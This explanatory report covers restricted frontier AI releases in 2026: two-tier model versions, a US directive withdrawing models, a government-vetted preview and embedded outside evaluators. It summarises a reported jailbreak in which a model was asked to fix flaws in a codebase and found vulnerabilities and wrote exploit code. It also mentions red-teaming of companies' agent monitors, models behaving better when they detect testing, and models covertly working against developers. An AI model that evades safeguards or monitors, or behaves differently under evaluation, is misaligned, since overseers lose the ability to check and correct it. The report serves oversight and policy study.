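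The main argument against releasing the model in two versions is that preventing misuse now depends entirely on the safeguards. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into a partner's account. Anyone who pays for Fable is already using the same weights as Mythos 5 and only needs to get past the filters. A universal jailbreak would give whoever found it something close to Mythos 5, and they could share it with others.

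Anthropic responds that it does not need perfect safeguards. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. This is plausible because Anthropic hosts the model and can retrain a classifier or close an account within days. The approach works well against ordinary criminals, who mostly want something cheap that works many times. It is weaker against a well-funded group willing to spend a week on one exploit, since the group keeps the exploit after Anthropic has fixed the filter. For biology, Anthropic concedes that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, which an invitation list would not prevent either.

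Another objection is that Anthropic alone decides which subjects count as dangerous. *Behold Mythos!* compared the limit on AI development to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing software. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards, but admits it is unsure how serious this risk is. The worry may well be sincere, but the rule also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders have far less evidence to justify it than they have for the blocks on hacking.

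## The US government decides who gets access, June and July 2026

In the cases described so far, the developer chose who could use its restricted model, although the White House had opposed one expansion of Project Glasswing. Over four weeks in June and July 2026, the US government took over many of these decisions. It issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, and approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

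| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners |
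| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order

According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one, which he had worried could weaken America's technological lead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, deals with "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models pass.

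Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order puts the 30 days before the release to partners, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. A developer that followed every step would give the model to the government, then to the jointly chosen partners, then to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

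All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The order's disclaimer stops agencies from using this section to create such a requirement, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

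### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after releasing the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

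Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true because Lutnick named a risk but did not explain how the models created it.

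Unlike the earlier restrictions, the government's directive covered part of a developer's own workforce. OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff had kept using GPT-2, GPT-3 and Mythos Preview while outsiders waited, but for two weeks Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign employees could use its newest models. The directive was still not a pause, since Anthropic could go on training new models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

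Export controls govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

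The controls can reach people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing controlled source code to a visiting Canadian in Boston counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some support in the public record for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

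A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights or code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

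According to the Harvard essay, Commerce might respond that access to a model could give away the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities through distillation. That argument is awkward for Anthropic to dismiss, since it has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay rejects the argument by comparing models to compiled software. Experts can sometimes work compiled software back into source code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule still exempts it, so the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not been enough to trigger the rule before.

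On 18 June, members of Congress sent Commerce a letter asking whether it had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

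Whether or not the courts uphold the directive, it worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. Shevlane had suggested that governments might set the terms of structured access. The US government did so in June, and could then use the developer's control over access to have a model withdrawn.

### The flaw Amazon reported

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a launch partner in Project Glasswing. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

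Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it concluded that Amazon's technique had bypassed the filters only for requests within that margin.

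If these results are right, the technique gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Anthropic was repeating Amazon's examples, so the results do not show the most that a skilled attacker could have done with the technique. But the UK AI Security Institute's testers had already got further than this before the launch. Amazon's finding, at least as Anthropic describes it, was therefore a poor reason to recall a model that the government had helped to test. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

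The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this. According to Gizmodo, officials had told the government's main testing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the technical case for the directive was weak, but Anthropic is the source for CAISI's opinion.

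Some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. The restriction on GPT-5.6, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, counts against this because it shows that officials were also worried about a rival's model. The government did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing a directive, but OpenAI had not yet released its model, so there was nothing to recall.

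### From nationality to a list of organisations

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market.

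A German engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a German company could not, and neither could an American who had paid for Fable 5. Access now depended on the user's employer. This was much more practical, because a company knows whom it employs, while an online service does not usually know its users' nationality. It also weakened the case for the original rule, because if a foreign employee of a listed company was an acceptable risk, nationality had been a crude measure of danger.

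The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, which makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than Anthropic's filters. Trusted access in general is based on the same reasoning.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international, though it no longer needed a licence to give them access. The government therefore seems to have kept its influence over who got the model after losing the legal basis for it.

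### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. But two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch.

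The Next Web (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, each individually approved by the government. OpenAI's announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had only sent officials a list. But in a staff memo quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI did not publish the partners' names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

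The Next Web described the preview, which was OpenAI's response to a request, as going a step beyond the order's voluntary review. That review did not yet exist, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports the comparison. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI rated the model below Critical for cybersecurity.

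OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies, security workers and partners abroad. The company accepted a short delay as the best route to a general release within weeks. It also presented the phased release as a sensible response to uncertainty about the model's abilities, but this looks like making the best of the situation, since Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

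Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions. According to Quartz (2026), the general release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

### What changed during the restricted weeks

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, at the cost of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

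- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could learn the technique

Amazon's technique would probably score very low on the first, given Anthropic's tests with weaker models, and higher on the third, because it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government would have had something more definite to argue about in June.

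Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign staff to work beside government testers, provide computing power for their research, and tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Lutnick's second letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases but gave no further detail. Axios wrote that it was unclear exactly how the company had addressed the original concerns.

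OpenAI's safeguards sometimes blocked or delayed legitimate users, and the company wanted to learn from its preview whether those users could still do normal work. Before the preview, OpenAI had run more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks. Hired experts kept trying to break the safeguards during the preview. Axios did not report what CAISI tested for or found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

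The preview gave defenders little time. Open-source maintainers needed about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so even a flaw that a partner found on the first day might still have been unpatched when the public got the model.

### How a request can work like an order

OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it came in the same month that the government had taken a competitor's newest models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the directive to Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer and made the programme voluntary in name only.

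The timing does not prove that OpenAI complied out of fear. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that giving officials early access can help a company win potentially lucrative government contracts. Still, any company planning to refuse would have had to consider what Commerce had shown it could do in an afternoon.

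The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned that the order's review periods and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was describing the system as involuntary licensing in practice, and said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based".

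The administration's case is that models with these abilities arrived before any formal process existed. Officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards, and Axios's source denied that the government was suddenly becoming stricter. The restrictions were also short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 went to the public 13 days after its preview began. Acting quickly can matter a great deal if someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model that anyone can use, and few formal procedures would have been as fast. But speed helps only if officials judge the danger correctly, and in Anthropic's case they probably overestimated it.

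Many of the critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic says it should have that power under a transparent process set by law, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center's main concern is that, without public rules, a president could abuse the power by secretly making one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Published criteria and a right of appeal, which some bills before Congress might provide, would make favouritism much easier to detect.

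### David Sacks and the cost of delay

David Sacks, Trump's former AI and cryptocurrency czar, objected to the restrictions altogether. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win a global AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Chinese developers would not face these delays. The investor Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because AI companies might be worth less if the government could delay their best products.

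In May, Amodei had estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic's, so delays of two or three weeks are small by comparison. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if every new model had to wait, especially since the order allows 30 days for the government alone. Uncertainty also hurts companies, because they cannot plan a launch when they don't know what officials will ask for. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

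The start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that clear rules could lead developers to train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer. This is a reasonable argument for keeping test questions secret, but it does not justify secrecy about who decides, how long a review takes, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

### Users outside the United States

The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, called the ban on foreign users "chaotic". RUSI was more concerned about its lasting effects. Allied countries had learned that the US government could cut off their access to a leading model overnight, and many of the people who lost access were doing defensive security work. RUSI expects this to encourage governments to build their own models, as a group of British companies had just announced plans to do, or to rely more on open-weight models, many of which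 are Chinese. A foreign company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not lose access in a sudden American ban.

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* also treats the American system as a question of other countries' AI sovereignty. For a foreign government, reliable access may matter as much as the quality of the model. A slightly weaker model that nobody can withdraw could be the better choice for running a hospital or a power grid.

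RUSI does not object to governments examining models. It notes that the EU's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but under a published law, whereas officials acting under the American order apply a classified threshold and see the model before any other country can. RUSI wants whoever sets the tiers of access to publish the criteria and give those left out some way to challenge the decision.

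The case for using nationality is that the threat Lutnick described came from foreign intelligence services, and export law already distinguishes citizens from foreigners. But a capable intelligence service could easily work through an American company or a borrowed login, as the Discord group did to reach Mythos Preview. The rule also excluded millions of people with no military ties. A list of approved organisations is better targeted, though it excludes even more people.

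### The framework since August

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August they went through it with a small group of companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

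Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at the White House, who spoke to Axios for an article also called *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access is also limited, though Axios did not specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, the review would restrict internal use, which staged access normally does not do.

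Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix problems. Officials from different parts of the administration take part in each review, so no single office is clearly responsible for the result.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them. Leaving them out spares small developers a burden, but a review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

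Critics told Nolan (2026) that the secrecy might let the government decide who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework.

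On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

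It is also unclear how independent the government's testers are. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a longer name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may make coordination easier, but it also brings the testers closer to the political officials who decide on releases.

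The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether releases such as Claude Fable 5.2 in November went through the 30-day process. It is known to help choose users in at least one case, the review of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

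## Access for outside evaluators

The members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak got restricted models to help them secure software. An outside evaluator needs access to find out what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the developer's account of it is accurate. Customer access is not enough for this work. A bank that scans its own code with Mythos learns a lot about the code and something about the model, but it has no reason to check whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon, and it can't see how Anthropic trained it.

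### From ordinary queries to talking with staff

An evaluator who can only send queries as a customer does can test what the public could get out of a product and try to jailbreak its safeguards, but can only poorly measure what the underlying model can do. Anyone who tested the public version of Fable 5 for hacking skills in June would mostly have received refusals or answers from the weaker Opus 4.8.

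An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards switched off can measure what it would do for a vetted user, someone with a universal jailbreak, or a thief with a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning can reveal more, because a little extra training can bring out abilities that a model normally refuses to use. Testing this matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them could also fine-tune the model.

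Some evaluators can also study how a model reaches its answers. They may read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before replying, or measure activity inside the network. A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested, and evaluators might not be able to tell this from its answers alone.

However many queries evaluators run, they also need documents and conversations with staff to find out how the company trained the model, whether its monitoring covers everything employees do with the model, and what anyone did about the last warning.

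Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, because access to its weights and internal activity allows stronger attacks and closer study. They added that access to code, documentation and the developer's own test results lets auditors examine how a company works and aim their tests better. Evaluators also need enough time, since they may learn less from two days with full access than from two months with partial access.

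Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, some of the worst risks of losing control of a model arise while the developer is using it internally, often long before release. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Third, models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

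Evaluators who first get access at the restricted stage of a release are also too late to protect the developer from its own model. Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos Preview for about two months when the first Glasswing partners got it. An evaluator who got access with those partners could still have helped protect the public.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. It had partial success against Fable 5's safeguards, but this did not delay the model's release.

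The US expanded its testing of powerful AI models in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated these from agreements reached under President Biden.

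These tests can affect a release more than the British ones can. GPT-5.6's general release, for example, had to wait for CAISI's tests. But CAISI's public reports are paused, so outsiders know very little about how long the tests took, what methods CAISI used or how the model scored. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that independent scholars cannot check evaluations under the government's secret framework and must take the word of the White House and the companies. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American model has the same problem.

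### METR's tests

METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It published a summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI's limited preview began, and one on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

METR also reviews companies' written safety arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A reviewer working from documents can find gaps in such an argument but still depends on the company for most of the facts.

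METR has been able to attack AI companies' internal monitoring directly. In March 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. One or two people found them in three weeks, which suggests the systems had received little outside scrutiny.

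### The promise of employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how they are trained. Amodei compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

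Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to get this access. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

The METR team has six members, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

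### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR began a large assessment at Anthropic before the September promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

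METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

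METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. An evaluator who could only query the models could have measured how good each released model was, but would have had little basis for estimating how much AI, extra staff and extra computing power each contributed to the speed-up.

The interviews and data also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

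Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. This right was much broader than the set categories for redaction that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, possibly because the work began before the new arrangement. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing. Its future reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

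### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Each has a separate subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
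| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during that run, and its training, testing and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, their raw chains of thought, and selected tests and safety documents |
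| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing activity inside the models | Model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. GPT-6 and GPT-6 Cyber came out before the work began, so the reports can't affect their release but may affect later models.

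Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

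The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. Apollo's case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the dangers models pose before release, and those are the models Transluce can't discuss in public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will learn about them because it receives the unredacted report.

Apollo's staff can talk to some OpenAI employees. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

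Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee with a safety complaint hesitate to contact the team.

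OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought the four groups were well chosen and the work was valuable, but that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. The criticism seems right, since one of the assessors says the same about its own access. OpenAI calls the programme a "pilot", so it could still keep the promise later, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access for a second assessment in early 2027.

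Neither company has said that its evaluators can stop a training run or a release. The evaluators can investigate, complain to senior people and publish. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

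### The White House Accord

Between Altman's promise and the first announcements, six companies made a weaker commitment to outside scrutiny. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

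1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

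This resembles the way large companies check their accounts. It gives the auditor somewhat more influence than publication alone would, because the board committee is supposed to act on the findings. But the accord is only two pages long, including a page of signatures, so it has little room to define how much an auditor may see. It also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in much the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

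Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier promise. A company can plausibly satisfy the accord with a six-week visit by approved staff, but it could not describe that visit as employee-like access.

### Those who could not look

None of the evaluators that Anthropic or OpenAI named is a university or a government body. Academic researchers can study the public models, but to learn how Mythos 5 behaves without Fable's filters, or how OpenAI trained GPT-6, they have to rely on the companies or on the few groups inside them. Anthropic's programme for biologists lets them use the model for biology but doesn't give them access to the training records.

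The EU's AI Office, at least in law, can demand information from a company without waiting for an invitation. But this gives it less direct access than having its own staff work inside the company.

Britain has had better access than most countries through its AI Security Institute, but its Parliament has not. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted report. A week later Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

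Those are legitimate reasons. Anyone worried about the pace of AI development should not want Anthropic's best research methods to reach its rivals, and a parliamentary committee has a harder time keeping secrets than a small nonprofit does. Even METR, a small nonprofit, disclosed two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Still, Anthropic could have offered the committee a confidential briefing, which would have carried less risk than handing over a document, but White did not propose one in the letter.

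### Whether evaluators who need permission are independent

A company that chooses its evaluators, approves their staff and decides what they see can also decline to invite them back. Evaluators know this, and it may affect what they write even if nobody asks them to change anything. Transluce hopes its pilot will lead to a larger programme inside AI companies, so it has something to lose by upsetting OpenAI.

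Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its work there, only free use of the models, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire looks less independent because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

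Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on companies for access. To address this, Transluce publishes what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, which makes a refusal embarrassing. METR's record is better evidence of independence than any policy, since it publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold and reported that the company had removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic has continued to work with METR. But that report called the overall risk low, and it would be much harder for Anthropic to tolerate a finding that its next model was too dangerous to release.

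A law requiring outside evaluators would help more, because a company could no longer end scrutiny by ending a contract. It might still look for a more lenient evaluator unless someone else made the choice. Public companies also hire their own auditors, but they can't drop auditing because they dislike the results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

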